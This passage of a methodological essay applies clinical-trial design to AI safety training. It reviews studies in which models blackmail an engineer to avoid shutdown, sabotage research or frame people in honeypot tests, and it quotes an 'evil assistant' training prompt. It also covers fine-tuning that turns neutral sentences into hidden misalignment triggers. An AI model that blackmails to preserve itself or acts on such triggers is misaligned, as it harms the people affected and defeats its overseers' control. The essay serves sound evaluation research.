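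The dismantling result of 0.01 is harder to dismiss, because 30 studies together make an average benefit above 0.12 unlikely. But it averages over only the parts researchers chose to remove. Ten of the studies removed the eye movements from EMDR, a trauma therapy in which patients move their eyes from side to side, and many of these seem intended to show that the movements do nothing. Researchers who add a part, by contrast, usually expect it to help. They may be good at guessing which parts matter, or their hopes may influence the results. Either would help explain why adding parts seems to do more than removing them.

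Extra treatment time doesn't seem to explain the benefit of added parts. In 26 of the additive studies, both groups had the same number of sessions, and in eight, the group with the added part had more. The effect at the end of treatment was 0.14 in both kinds of study.

In a study of safety training, the formula gives the number of training runs per arm. Suppose repeated runs of the same method give harmful-response rates with a standard deviation of two percentage points. A part of the method that lowers the rate by two points then has an effect size of 1, and a study needs roughly 16 runs per arm to detect it reliably. If the part lowers the rate by ten points, three runs per arm are enough. An experiment with one run per arm can find parts with very large effects, but it can't show that the other parts have no effect.

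### What removing one part measures

Even a very large dismantling study can measure a part's effect only alongside the other parts patients received. Watkins and Newbold (2020), in *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works*, explain this with the depression trial. Three parts, each present or absent, make eight possible combinations, and the trial tested three. All three included behavioural activation, so the trial can't show what activation does. It also shows the effect of work on automatic thoughts only in patients who were also getting activation.

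Watkins and Newbold call this a simple effect, meaning the effect of one part while the others stay at one particular setting. A main effect is the average over all the settings of the other parts. The two can be very different. Here are two hypothetical training methods, each with parts A and B:

| Parts included | Harmful responses if A and B overlap | Harmful responses if A and B need each other |
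|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20% | 20% |
| A only | 5% | 18% |
| B only | 5% | 18% |
| Both | 4% | 4% |

If the parts overlap, removing either one raises the rate by only one point. A dismantling study would make both look nearly useless, even though removing both would leave the model no safer than before training. If the parts depend on each other, removing either one raises the rate by 14 points. Adding those two effects would credit the parts with a 28-point reduction, when the whole method lowered the rate by only 16. The main effect of A is eight points in both cases.

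Bell and colleagues give a medical example of overlap. If chemotherapy and radiation together worked no better against some cancers than either one alone, each treatment could still be effective on its own, and nobody should conclude that the benefit came from attention and hope.

The order of the parts can also affect how useful each one appears. Patients often improve most early in therapy, so whatever comes first gets much of the credit, and a later part looks unnecessary when it is left out. Training has a similar problem when an early stage lowers the harmful-response rate so far that a later stage has little left to improve.

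A factorial design tests every combination of parts, so it would reveal the interactions between them. Combining existing studies is a poor substitute. *Dismantling cognitive-behaviour therapy for panic disorder* looked for interactions between components and found none, but its data were too sparse to rule them out. *Dismantling Psychological Interventions for Youth with Complex Trauma* assumes that the effects of the components simply add up.

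### *Teaching Claude Why*

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several developers sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic looked for training that would prevent this. In the main experiments, researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 further and measured its average misalignment rate on three honeypots, scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Before this further training, the rate was 22%.

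The first experiment trained the model on situations like the test. Claude generated tens of thousands of scenarios in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. An AI judge kept the roughly 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation. Training on these lowered the misalignment rate only to 15%. Selecting transcripts with the preference model, a program that scores responses during reinforcement learning, was even less effective.

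Next, they added an instruction to the system prompt while the model wrote the responses, then deleted it before training. The best version described, in three sentences, an assistant that thinks carefully about the role of AI, is open about its uncertainty, opposes deception, and objects to unjust rules but leaves the final decision to humans. The same filter removed any responses that showed bad behaviour. Training on the remaining responses lowered the rate to about 3%, and a larger set lowered it to about 1%.

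They also built a set of "difficult advice", in which the user faces the ethical dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. This looks much less like the test, since the assistant has no temptation of its own and takes no actions. With only 3 million tokens, it did as well as the larger set of honeypots. They made it in six steps:

1. Divide Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave, into sections.
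2. Generate scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem.
3. Have Claude draft the prompt.
4. Have Claude review and rewrite the prompt.
5. Generate a response under a temporary instruction to follow the constitution.
6. Show Claude the whole conversation and the relevant section of the constitution, and have it rewrite the response to fit better.

They then removed step 4 and step 6 separately.

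| Training data | Tokens | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Honeypots, filtered for good conduct | About 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots, responses written under the best instruction | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same method, larger set | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Difficult advice, all six steps | 3 million | About 1% |
| Difficult advice without prompt rewriting | Not given | 2% |
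| Difficult advice without response rewriting | Not given | 19% |

The advice set also gave the best overall result on a broader automated audit, ahead of both the small and the large honeypot sets. This makes it less likely that the model only learned to pass the three honeypots.

### What the comparisons isolate

The sets behind the 15% and 3% results contain similar scenarios, and the assistant resists the temptation in both, so the good conduct itself can't explain the 12-point difference. The number of examples probably can't either, because Kutasov and colleagues repeated some of these measurements with 8,000 transcripts in every set and got similar results.

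The initial drop from 22% to 15% is harder to interpret. It could come from the examples of good conduct or from any further training on long tasks with tools. Training on a control set of similar tasks without a dilemma would help separate these explanations. Some of the drop could also be chance, since Kutasov and colleagues report no repeated training runs. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the difference between 19% and 1%.

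Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons in the training examples matter more than the actions. In the responses written under the instruction, the assistant more often reasons about its ethics and values instead of just ignoring the temptation. Extended thinking was off in all these sets, so this reasoning is the explanation the user sees. Their conclusion is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it directly.

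Psychotherapy research has the same gap between a result and its explanation. *The neglect of treatment-construct validity in psychotherapy research* (Lundh, Petersson and Wolgast, 2016) distinguishes the treatment package, everything the patients received, from the treatment model, the theory of why it works. A good trial can show that the package worked. To support the theory, it also has to rule out other differences between the packages being compared, such as more sessions or better therapists.

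In Anthropic's experiment, the instruction may also have made responses longer, more cautious or more deferential to humans. Each set has 8,000 transcripts, but the transcripts in one set could still be longer than those in another. The appendix also lists six shorter instructions, each about a single theme of the combined one, such as honesty, transparency or deference, which makes this a dismantling study of the instruction itself. The combined instruction did best, but that could be because it produced better reasons or because it changed the responses more.

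Removing step 4, which rewrites prompts, made no clear difference, since the resulting rate of 2% is within the error bars of the full method's 1%. The rate without step 4 was already so low that the step could hardly have improved it, so this result doesn't show that prompt rewriting is useless. Removing step 6, which rewrites responses, raised the rate to 19%, which Kutasov and colleagues describe as a 19-fold difference due to that one step. This is the effect of rewriting responses when the other five steps are in place. They don't report what happens without step 5, the temporary instruction, and they suggest that a newer model could perhaps do steps 5 and 6 together.

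Step 6 also combines several changes. Claude gets a second attempt at the response, sees the relevant section of the constitution, and is told to follow it as closely as possible. Asking Claude to improve the response without showing it the constitution would measure the effect of a second attempt alone.

The advice and honeypot sets differ in more than their subject, so comparing them doesn't show that advice is a better kind of training data. The description of the honeypot set doesn't include a rewriting step like step 6. Without that step, the advice set gave 19%, far worse than the 3% from honeypots written under an instruction. The honeypot set was also much larger and closer to the test, which could explain why it did better. To find out whether advice is better, Anthropic could rewrite the honeypot responses the same way and train on equal amounts of each.

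Kutasov and colleagues also don't report the prompt baseline, which is the original Sonnet 4 tested with the best instruction in its system prompt. In the notation used earlier, Y(w₀, p₀, d) is 22% and Y(w₁, p₀, d) is about 3%, but Y(w₀, p₁, d) is missing. Measuring it would require no training, because the instruction already exists. If the prompted model also scored 3%, the replacement value of training would be zero. If it scored 15%, the filtering and training would have achieved something that the instruction alone did not.

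By contrast, another instruction in the appendix, which told the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals, made the model behave worse. Placing it in front of well-behaved responses during training reduced misalignment by more, according to the appendix, presumably because the model learned to behave well despite a bad prompt. This is further evidence that the behaviour depends heavily on the system prompt, which makes the missing baseline more important.

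### Documents, stories and reinforcement learning

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, before a short stage of ordinary chat training. Training on a large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In their first experiment with stories, the baseline model had no document stage. A fairer control would be a model trained on the same amount of unrelated text, as in the alignment midtraining study.

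They tested the effect of document format more carefully, by turning each document into a conversation in which a user asks a question and the assistant gives the same information. Models trained on the documents did better than models trained on the conversations on factual questions about the constitution, and slightly better on open-ended questions about values. Because the content was nearly the same, the format is the likely cause.

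In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues added about 12,000 stories to the documents, and misalignment fell by a factor of between 1.3 and 3. Many of the stories showed an AI with good "mental health", such as one that set healthy boundaries or stayed calm in a difficult conversation. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know whether this theme matters or whether any stories about a kind and ethical AI would have the same effect. The stories also added about 30 million tokens, so the extra text could also explain the drop. Replacing them with equally long stories about a kind AI, without the psychological theme, would test whether the theme matters. Using stories without any AI would help show whether the amount of text does.

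A further experiment tested whether the benefits survive reinforcement learning, using four versions of a smaller model:

| Version | Constitution documents | Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Generic |
| 2 | Yes | Generic |
| 3 | Yes | High-quality examples of harmless behaviour |
| 4 | Yes | High-quality answers about the model's values |

The benefit of the documents persisted, and Kutasov and colleagues report that documents and reinforcement learning worked better in combination. Comparing versions 1 and 2 before and after reinforcement learning can support that claim, because it covers all four combinations of documents and reinforcement learning. But no version has the high-quality fine-tuning without the documents, so the experiment can show what that fine-tuning adds to a model trained on the documents, but not what it does alone. The depression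 trial had the same problem with behavioural activation, which every patient received.

Finally, they changed the reinforcement learning itself by adding tool definitions and more varied system prompts to some of the chat exercises. The model never needed the tools, and the users' requests stayed the same. Scores on the honeypots improved slightly faster. They report this gain for both changes together, so it's unclear whether the tools, the prompts or the combination caused it.

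### Making ablations more informative

Machine-learning researchers call the removal of a part an ablation, and papers that introduce a new method often include several. An ablation has the same logic as a dismantling study, but researchers usually choose parts that are easy to switch off, such as a step in a data pipeline, rather than parts like "learning the reasons for good behaviour".

Morimoto, Lindbergh and colleagues (2026), in *Active Ingredients in Digital Cognitive Interventions*, propose a stricter approach for computer programs that train attention and memory. Researchers would specify in advance the program's parts, the process each part should affect, and how to measure that process. A null result would then be more informative. If patients don't improve even though a part changed its intended process, the theory is probably wrong, but if the process didn't change, the theory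 remains untested.

For *Teaching Claude Why*, the process would be ethical reasoning. Researchers could count how often the trained model gives an ethical reason when responding to the honeypots, as well as how often it misbehaves. The appendix includes examples of this reasoning before and after training, but no count.

Removing part of the training data also makes the dataset smaller, so any loss of effect could be due to its size. Adding more of the remaining data restores the size but increases the dose of everything else. Adding neutral examples instead avoids that increase, provided they really are neutral. A developer with a fixed training budget may care most about the comparison that adds more of the remaining data, while a researcher who wants to explain the effect needs the one that adds neutral examples.

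Researchers usually tune the full method and then run each ablation with the same settings. The reduced version might do better with a different learning rate or more training, so the comparison can exaggerate the importance of the removed part. The method's inventors may also hope that every part matters, whereas many researchers who removed the eye movements from EMDR hoped to find that the movements made no difference. Tuning each version equally would reduce this bias.

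The response-rewriting step would be a good place to try all this, because its effect was so large. Suppose the benefit comes from the explanations in the rewritten responses, from better advice, or simply from clearer writing. Four versions of the advice set would distinguish these possibilities:

| Last step of the pipeline | If explanations matter | If better advice matters | If clearer writing matters |
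|---|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 19% (measured) | 19% (measured) | 19% (measured) |
| Rewriting for clarity only | High | High | Low |
| Rewriting with the constitution, then deleting the explanations | High | Low | Low |
| Rewriting with the constitution | About 1% (measured) | About 1% (measured) | About 1% (measured) |

A mixed result, such as 10% in one of the middle rows, would suggest that more than one of these matters. Training each version five times, at 3 million tokens per run, would take 60 million tokens, less than Anthropic used for one run on the larger honeypot set.

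## How are the effects of training and prompting separated in numbers?

The hypothetical case still lacks one measurement, the trained model with the instruction in its prompt. Suppose somebody runs that test and gets 3%. All four combinations of training and instruction now have a harmful-response rate:

| | No instruction | With the instruction | Effect of the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 20% | 6% | 14 points |
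| Trained model | 4% | 3% | 1 point |
| Effect of training | 16 points | 3 points | |

With every combination tested, this is a factorial design. (The decoding settings d stay the same throughout, so the notation here leaves them out.) The table gives every quantity the case needs:

- Effect of training without the instruction: Y(w₀, p₀) − Y(w₁, p₀) = 20 − 4 = 16 points
- Added value of training: Y(w₀, p₁) − Y(w₁, p₁) = 6 − 3 = 3 points
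- Replacement value of training: Y(w₀, p₁) − Y(w₁, p₀) = 6 − 4 = 2 points
- Interaction: 16 − 3 = 13 points

The interaction is how much smaller the effect of training is when the instruction is already there (16 − 3 = 13). It is also how much smaller the effect of the instruction is on the trained model (14 − 1 = 13). Walter and Belo (2023), in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, write the interaction as p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀, where the subscripts show which of two treatments a group received. Here that is 3 − 4 − 6 + 20 = 13.

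The main effect of training, its average with and without the instruction, is (16 + 3)/2 = 9.5 points. This average uses the data efficiently when there is no interaction. With an interaction of 13 points, it doesn't match the effect for any operator, because every operator either uses the instruction or doesn't. *Estimands for factorial trials* (Kahan, Morris and colleagues, 2022) therefore recommends that researchers state which effect they mean: one treatment without the other, one added to the other, both compared with neither, or one treatment when people use the other as they normally would. If 80% of a model's operators use the instruction, whatever the model's training, the effect of training under normal use is 0.2 × 16 + 0.8 × 3 = 5.6 points.

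### The floor at zero

Most of the 13-point interaction arises because a rate can't fall below 0%, not from interference between training and the instruction. If their effects simply added up, the two together would lower the rate by 30 points, from 20% to −10%. Even if the combination brought the rate down to 0%, the interaction would be 10 points, so only 3 of the 13 points depend on how well the two work together.

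Ratios avoid such impossible predictions. Training leaves a fifth (4/20) of the harmful responses without the instruction and half (3/6) with it. Researchers can also use odds, the harmful share divided by the harmless share. A harmful share of 20% gives odds of 0.25.

| Scale | Training without the instruction | Training with it | Interaction | Rate for both, if there were no interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
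| Difference | −16 points | −3 points | 13 points | −10% (impossible) |
| Ratio | × 0.20 | × 0.50 | 2.5 | 1.2% |
| Odds ratio | × 0.17 | × 0.48 | 2.9 | 1.1% |

(On the two ratio scales, an interaction of 1 means none. Statisticians usually take logarithms of the odds, which turns multiplication into addition. The effects of training are then −1.79 and −0.72, and the interaction is 1.07.)

On the ratio scale, independent effects multiply. If training prevents 80% of harmful responses and the instruction independently prevents 70%, the two together would reduce a baseline rate of 20% to 0.2 × 0.3 × 20% = 1.2%. The rate with both was 3%, so they seem to prevent many of the same responses.

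If the combination had scored 1.2%, there would be no interaction on the ratio scale but an 11.2-point interaction on the difference scale. Walter and Belo point out that if there is no interaction on one scale, there is one on another. The claim that training and prompting interact therefore means little until the writer names the scale. Publishing all four rates lets an operator use differences to see how many harmful responses training will prevent, and lets a researcher use ratios to see whether two methods overlap.

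Ratios are unstable when rates are near zero. On a test of 100 requests, a 3% rate is three harmful responses. If the trained model with the instruction had given one harmful response instead of three, the ratio interaction would have been 0.83 instead of 2.5, and the two methods would seem to reinforce each other. A harder test, on which all four rates are well above zero, makes the results easier to interpret on every scale.

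### "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing"

*Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, which trained a Llama 2 chat model on school mathematics, reports an interaction between fine-tuning and prompting that a floor effect cannot explain. It recommends a strategy called "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing", which leaves the safety prompt out during fine-tuning and includes it when people use the model. The test had 400 direct harmful requests, and a response counted as harmful only if GPT-4 gave it the worst of five ratings. The rates for the fine-tuned models are averages over three training runs.

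| Model | Tested without the safety prompt | Tested with it |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2.75% | 0.00% |
| Fine-tuned without the safety prompt | 11.00% | 1.08% |
| Fine-tuned with the safety prompt | 6.83% | 18.08% |

(Elsewhere the paper gives 0.75% instead of 0.00%, and 1.83% instead of 1.08%, for what appear to be the same conditions.)

At test time, the safety prompt lowers the harmful rate by 9.9 points for the model trained without it and raises it by 11.3 points for the model trained with it. The difference between these two effects, the interaction, is 21.2 points. On average across the two models, the prompt appears to raise the rate by 0.7 points, so a reader who looked only at the average would conclude that it does almost nothing.

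The recommended strategy removed some of the benefit of fine-tuning. The model solved 30.0% of the mathematics problems, compared with 33.5% when the safety prompt was present during both fine-tuning and testing. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the same strategy gave a harmful rate of 4.5%, compared with 27.0% when the safety prompt was present in both stages. The researchers don't know exactly why the strategy works. One plausible explanation is that a model fine-tuned on thousands of answered problems learns to answer whenever it sees the same template, even when the template includes a safety prompt.

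The mathematics training wasn't meant to make the model safer, but a further experiment added 2,483 examples of safe responses to harmful requests. The researchers trained both versions in the next table without the safety prompt. Besides the 400 direct requests, they had GPT-4 write 100 requests that begin like a mathematics problem and end by asking for something harmful.

| Training data | Direct requests, no prompt → safety prompt | Disguised requests, no prompt → safety prompt |
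|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 11.00% → 1.83% | 22% → 5% |
| Mathematics and safety examples | 0.25% → 0.75% | 14% → 4% |

The direct requests give nearly the same pattern as the hypothetical case. Safety training improves the result by 10.8 points without the prompt and 1.1 points with it, and its replacement value is 1.6 points. On the disguised requests, the replacement value is 5 − 14 = −9 points, so the prompt alone did better than safety training alone. The safety examples resembled the direct requests in style, which would explain why training did better than the prompt only on those requests. The nine-point difference is a rough estimate because it comes from a single run with the safety examples and only 100 disguised requests.

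### Inoculation prompting

A prompt used in training can also hide what a model has learned. In inoculation prompting, developers fine-tune a model on examples of bad behaviour with a system prompt that requests or excuses that behaviour, and then remove the prompt. They hope the model will associate the behaviour with the prompt and behave well without it.

A small pre-registered experiment in 2026 shows why a test of this method needs all four cells. The experimenter fine-tuned the language model Qwen2.5-14B on bad medical advice. Four versions differed only in the system prompt used during training: no prompt, "You are a malicious, evil assistant.", neutral facts such as "Iceland has no mosquitoes at all.", or 2,500 paraphrases of the evil prompt. The controls were a fifth version trained on correct medical advice and the original model. An AI judge graded about 200,000 responses.

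Tested without a system prompt on 41 questions unrelated to medicine, the version trained with no prompt gave misaligned answers 37.4% of the time. The version trained with the evil prompt did so 3.6% of the time, about the same as the original model's 3.7%. With neutral facts the rate was 14.3%. The experimenter then restored the training prompts on a set of eight questions:

| Sentence in the system prompt | Model trained with it | Original model |
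|---|---|---|
| "You are a malicious, evil assistant." | 36.8% | 39.7% |
| "Iceland has no mosquitoes at all." | 22.6% | 0.2% |

With no system prompt, the two trained models had scored 0.0% and 0.4% on these questions. The evil sentence makes the original model misbehave too, so a trained model's misbehavior under that prompt does not show that it has hidden misalignment. The mosquito sentence does not make the original model misbehave, so training must have turned it into a trigger. Without the original model's results, both trained models would appear to have hidden misalignment that their prompts brought back.

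Four new factual sentences, such as "Venus rotates in the opposite direction.", triggered the same model 17% to 24% of the time. The experimenter added that test after seeing earlier results, whereas the comparison in the table was pre-registered. All of these results come from one base model and one set of bad advice, so the exact triggers may well differ with other models or other advice.

In larger experiments, reported in *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the evil prompt, eight times with different seeds. These models gave misaligned answers even under harmless system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI." The original GPT-4.1 and models trained on secure code did not. In the Qwen experiment, by contrast, neutral sentences had no such effect on the model trained with the evil prompt.

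Dubiński and colleagues also retested the "educational" control from emergent misalignment research, in which users ask for insecure code for a class. GPT-4.1 models trained on it behaved well on ordinary questions, as in the original study. When the questions mentioned preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of their answers were misaligned, compared with almost none from models trained on secure code. For GPT-4o the rate was only 0.3%. The educational data is therefore less benign than it first seemed, at least for GPT-4.1.

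A study of safety training that tests a model only with one prompt and with no prompt could miss all of this. Testers can't try every prompt, but they can start with wordings close to those in the training data. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts bring back more of the suppressed behaviour when they produce internal values closer to those the training prompt produces. This similarity predicted a prompt's strength better than the similarity of the texts did, and testers can use it to rank candidate prompts.

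### How many requests a comparison needs

On the usual terms, an 80% chance of detection and a 5% risk of a false alarm, comparing two rates, p₁ and p₂, takes about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

requests per arm. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm and 0.84 the chance of detection. For 20% against 4%, this is 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.0384) / 0.0256, or about 61.

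| Comparison | Rates | Requests per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Training without the instruction | 20% and 4% | 61 |
| Added value | 6% and 3% | 750 |
| Replacement value | 6% and 4% | 1,860 |
| Interaction in points | All four | 130 |
| Interaction in log-odds | All four | 580 |

A study that compares the trained model with the instruction alone needs about 30 times as many requests as one that compares it with no instruction. Safety tests often have a few hundred requests, which is plenty for the easy comparison and hopeless for the hard one. So a researcher who adds a good prompt baseline and keeps the old test will probably find "no significant difference", even if training really is better. (The formula is a little optimistic for small samples. A corrected version in Walter and Belo's paper gives 76 instead of 61, and about 1,960 instead of 1,860.)

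Interactions usually need larger samples to detect than the effects of single treatments, as Kahan, Juszczak and colleagues (2025) note in *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials*. The 13-point interaction is an exception only because it is so large, and its size comes mostly from the fact that rates can't fall below zero. Detecting it with 130 requests per arm would therefore mainly confirm that limit.

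### Using the same requests in every arm

The formula assumes that each arm gets its own random sample of requests. When both models answer the same ones, researchers can compare them request by request, which is called a paired analysis. Requests that both models handle safely, or that both fail, say nothing about which is better. Only the disagreements count. If a share b of the requests draws a harmful response from the prompted model alone, and a share c from the trained model alone, the number of shared requests needed is about

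n = 7.85 × [b + c − (b − c)²] / (b − c)²

Suppose both models fail on the same 3% of requests, the prompted model also fails on another 3%, and the trained model also fails on a different 1%. Their failure rates are still 6% and 4%, but about 780 requests are now enough. If the trained model fails only on requests where the prompted model also fails, 385 are enough. If their failures are unrelated, pairing doesn't reduce the number needed, which is again 1,860.

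*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calls pairing a "free" gain in precision and recommends it wherever possible. Pairing requires results for each request, which developers seldom publish. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides software that turns a table of these results into a paired test with an interval. Applied to a public ranking of nine models, the software showed that three of the eight gaps between adjacent models could be due to chance.

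Averaging several responses to each request also makes smaller effects detectable. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes noise due to the choice of test questions from noise in a model's answers to them. In paired comparisons, the noise in the answers was usually larger, and averaging reduces it. On a test of 164 programming questions, pairing and averaging together cut the smallest significant difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

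Miller advises against reducing this noise by setting the temperature to zero, unless zero is the temperature of interest. A request that draws a harmful response 40% of the time at the normal temperature might never draw one at zero, and a request that draws one 60% of the time might always draw one. Responses to the same request would stop varying, but the differences between requests would grow, and the test would no longer measure how the model behaves at the normal temperature.

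If a test contains 100 requests in five phrasings each, the 500 items are not independent evidence, because a model that refuses one phrasing will probably refuse the others. When Miller treated each group of related questions as a unit, the error bars on one reading test became up to three times as wide. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles paraphrases the same way, by resampling whole questions.

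### When nothing goes wrong

When a trained model gives no harmful responses, the usual error bar has zero width, which would mean complete certainty. *Position* (2025), a paper on evaluations with fewer than a few hundred items, recommends other intervals for such cases, including the Wilson interval.

If the true failure rate is h, the chance of no failures in 300 independent trials is (1 − h)³⁰⁰, which is about 4.9% at h = 1%. A model with a rate above 1% would therefore pass all 300 trials less than 5% of the time, so 1% is a reasonable upper limit. (The two-sided Wilson interval gives 1.3%.) As a rule of thumb, the limit is 3 divided by the number of trials, so showing that a rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

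In the hypothetical case, a score of 0 in 300 for the trained model with the instruction would still be compatible with a true rate from 0% to 1%. Even if the 6% for the instruction alone were exact, training could then lower the rate by a further 5 to 6 points.

### Why more requests aren't enough

Testing more requests reduces only the uncertainty that comes from the choice of requests. The result could still have been different with other training runs, wordings of the instruction, or graders.

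Training runs with the same setup can produce very different results. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 ten times on data that gave it a Hitler persona, with an inoculation prompt about adopting an unexpected character. When tested with the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some of the models never called themselves Hitler and others did so in up to 90% of responses. A single run could therefore have suggested that the persona never appears or that it appears often, and asking that one model more questions would not have revealed the variation. *ufakzeka-1* (2026), a report on a tiny Turkish language model, describes three runs on identical data in which the model failed to describe its own identity correctly in 3, 9 and 18 of 50 trials. Larger models may vary less between runs, but this would need to be measured.

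The result also depends on how the safety instruction is worded. Suppose five versions of it give the untrained model harmful-response rates of 3%, 5%, 6%, 7% and 9%. Training then has a replacement value of two points against the average rate of 6%, but −1 point against the best wording. A developer who will ship one particular instruction needs only the result for that one, but a researcher who claims that training beats "prompting" has to treat the five as a sample of the instructions people might write. Their spread alone makes the two-point estimate uncertain by nearly three points either way.

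Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, splits the variance of a score into parts, each of which shrinks only when researchers take more of that particular thing. A simplified version for the replacement value is

variance = σ²(runs)/R + σ²(wordings)/V + σ²(requests)/N

where R, V and N are the numbers of training runs, wordings and shared requests. Take a standard deviation of 2 points between runs, the spread of the five wordings above, and the disagreements from the example with 780 requests:

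| Training runs | Wordings | Requests | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 500 | 3.1 points |
| 1 | 1 | 50,000 | 3.0 points |
| 5 | 5 | 500 | 1.6 points |

Using a hundred times as many requests barely reduces the standard error, while using five training runs and five prompt wordings halves it. Even then, the error is too large to reliably detect a two-point replacement value, which would take a standard error of about 0.7. For the study with 50,000 requests, the usual formula would give an error of only 0.1 points because it leaves out the variation between training runs and between prompt wordings.

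In Messing's safety example, with 141 responses from four models, the choice of AI grader accounted for 43.8% of the variance and the wording of the grader's instructions for less than 0.5%. Grader choice probably matters less when measuring how much training helps, because a strict grader is strict with both arms of the comparison and much of the difference between graders cancels out. The wording result covers only the grader's instructions, so it doesn't justify testing only one safety instruction.

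A study can report each source of variation separately:

| Source | What to vary | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | The items in the test | A paired error bar that groups related requests |
| Luck in the responses | Several responses per request | The number of responses and the average for each request |
| Training | Runs with different seeds | The score of every run |
| Instruction | Several wordings, chosen before the final test | The score of each wording, including the best |
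| Grader | At least two graders and a human check | The effect of training under each |

The most current official guidance on error bars in general is *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), from the US standards agency NIST. It separates a model's accuracy on the fixed questions in a test from its accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. Accuracy on the wider range needs a wider interval, and NIST's summary of the guidance, *New Report*, notes that two models can differ significantly on the test questions but not on the wider range. Safety claims are nearly always about the wider range, because no user will send exactly the requests in the test.

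The guidance favours a regression model that estimates the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each model. For the hypothetical case, the core of such a regression would be

log-odds of a harmful response = −1.39 − 1.79T − 1.37P + 1.07TP

where T is 1 for the trained model and 0 otherwise, and P is 1 when the instruction is present. The last term is the interaction. Researchers can add terms for requests, runs and wordings, and the regression then estimates how much each contributes. The coefficients for training and prompting will usually come out somewhat larger once it includes a term for each request, because odds ratios shrink when one averages over easy and hard cases.

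### Showing that a prompt does as well as training

A result of "no significant difference" doesn't show that an instruction does as well as safety training, so it doesn't support a developer's claim that the training isn't worth its cost. With 100 requests per arm and rates of 6% and 4%, the 95% interval for the difference runs from the prompt being 4 percentage points better to 8 points worse.

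Medical researchers use a non-inferiority trial for such claims. They decide in advance on a margin, the largest loss they would accept from using the cheaper or simpler treatment. The European Medicines Agency requires the whole 95% interval for the difference to lie on the right side of that margin, and the sponsor must justify the margin on both clinical and statistical grounds. (A draft successor, the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), was open for comment until May 2026.)

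Suppose the developer accepts up to 3 points more harmful responses, and a test with 2,000 requests per arm again gives 6% and 4%. The interval for the difference is 0.7 to 3.3 points, so the prompt narrowly fails because the upper end exceeds the 3-point margin. With a 4-point margin it would pass, even though the whole interval is above zero and the prompt is therefore worse than training. "Non-inferior" means only "not worse by more than the margin", so the claim means little without the margin.

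The margin has to be well below the 16 points by which training reduces harmful responses compared with no instruction, or a prompt with no effect could pass. Even half of that, 8 points, would be too generous for most products, because a prompt with an 11% harmful-response rate could pass against training's 4%. It makes more sense to base the margin on how much extra harm is acceptable. If a product receives 100,000 harmful requests a month, a margin of 3 points means accepting up to 3,000 more harmful responses a month to avoid the cost of training.

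A smaller margin takes more requests to test. If the prompted and trained models both have a true failure rate of 4%, a study needs about 670 requests per arm to show non-inferiority with a margin of 3 points, and about 6,000 with a margin of 1 point. Giving both models the same requests reduces these numbers if they fail on the same ones. Over-refusal needs its own margin, because a prompt could match training on harmful requests by refusing far more harmless ones.

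Careless work usually hides real differences, which makes non-inferiority easier to show. An easy test or an erratic grader brings the two arms' scores closer together, so the prompt can pass even if it is worse. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* builds on a method that includes two checks for this kind of problem. One compares two samples from the same model, where any difference is a false alarm. The other uses a case with a known difference, which a working test must detect. The untrained model without an instruction can serve as that case for the developer's claim. If the test can't distinguish its 20% from the trained model's 4%, it can't show that the prompt is as good as training.

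## What should a study show before it credits training?

Medical and AI researchers have written guidelines for trials and tests, and a standard for safety training can borrow most of its rules from them. But none of the guidelines below requires comparing the trained model with the same model given a good instruction instead of the training. The law doesn't require this either. The EU's AI Act obliges some developers of general-purpose models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols", but *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that the Act offers little guidance on what these evaluations should contain.

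### What existing guidelines leave out

The best-established model is medicine's *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which lists 30 items that every report of a randomised trial should include. Researchers have to describe the treatment and the comparator in enough detail for others to repeat them, state who was blinded, and report harms in each group. They also have to report any other care each group received, which in a study of safety training would be the system prompt and the filters.

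CONSORT covers reporting, though, and makes no recommendations about design. A study that compared a trained model with a model that had no instruction could satisfy every item by describing that weak comparison clearly. (Even so, clear reporting is worth having. A review of trials found that journals endorsing an earlier version reported 25 of 27 items more completely than other journals did, although the endorsement may not have been the cause.)

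*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (May 2026) covers the design of experiments that randomly assign people to work with or without AI and then measure how well they do. Under one of its 33 guidelines, the control group should get a placeholder interface with the same layout but the AI features switched off, which is close to a sham treatment. But the guidelines exclude studies that only run a model on a test, so they don't cover a comparison between two sets of weights.

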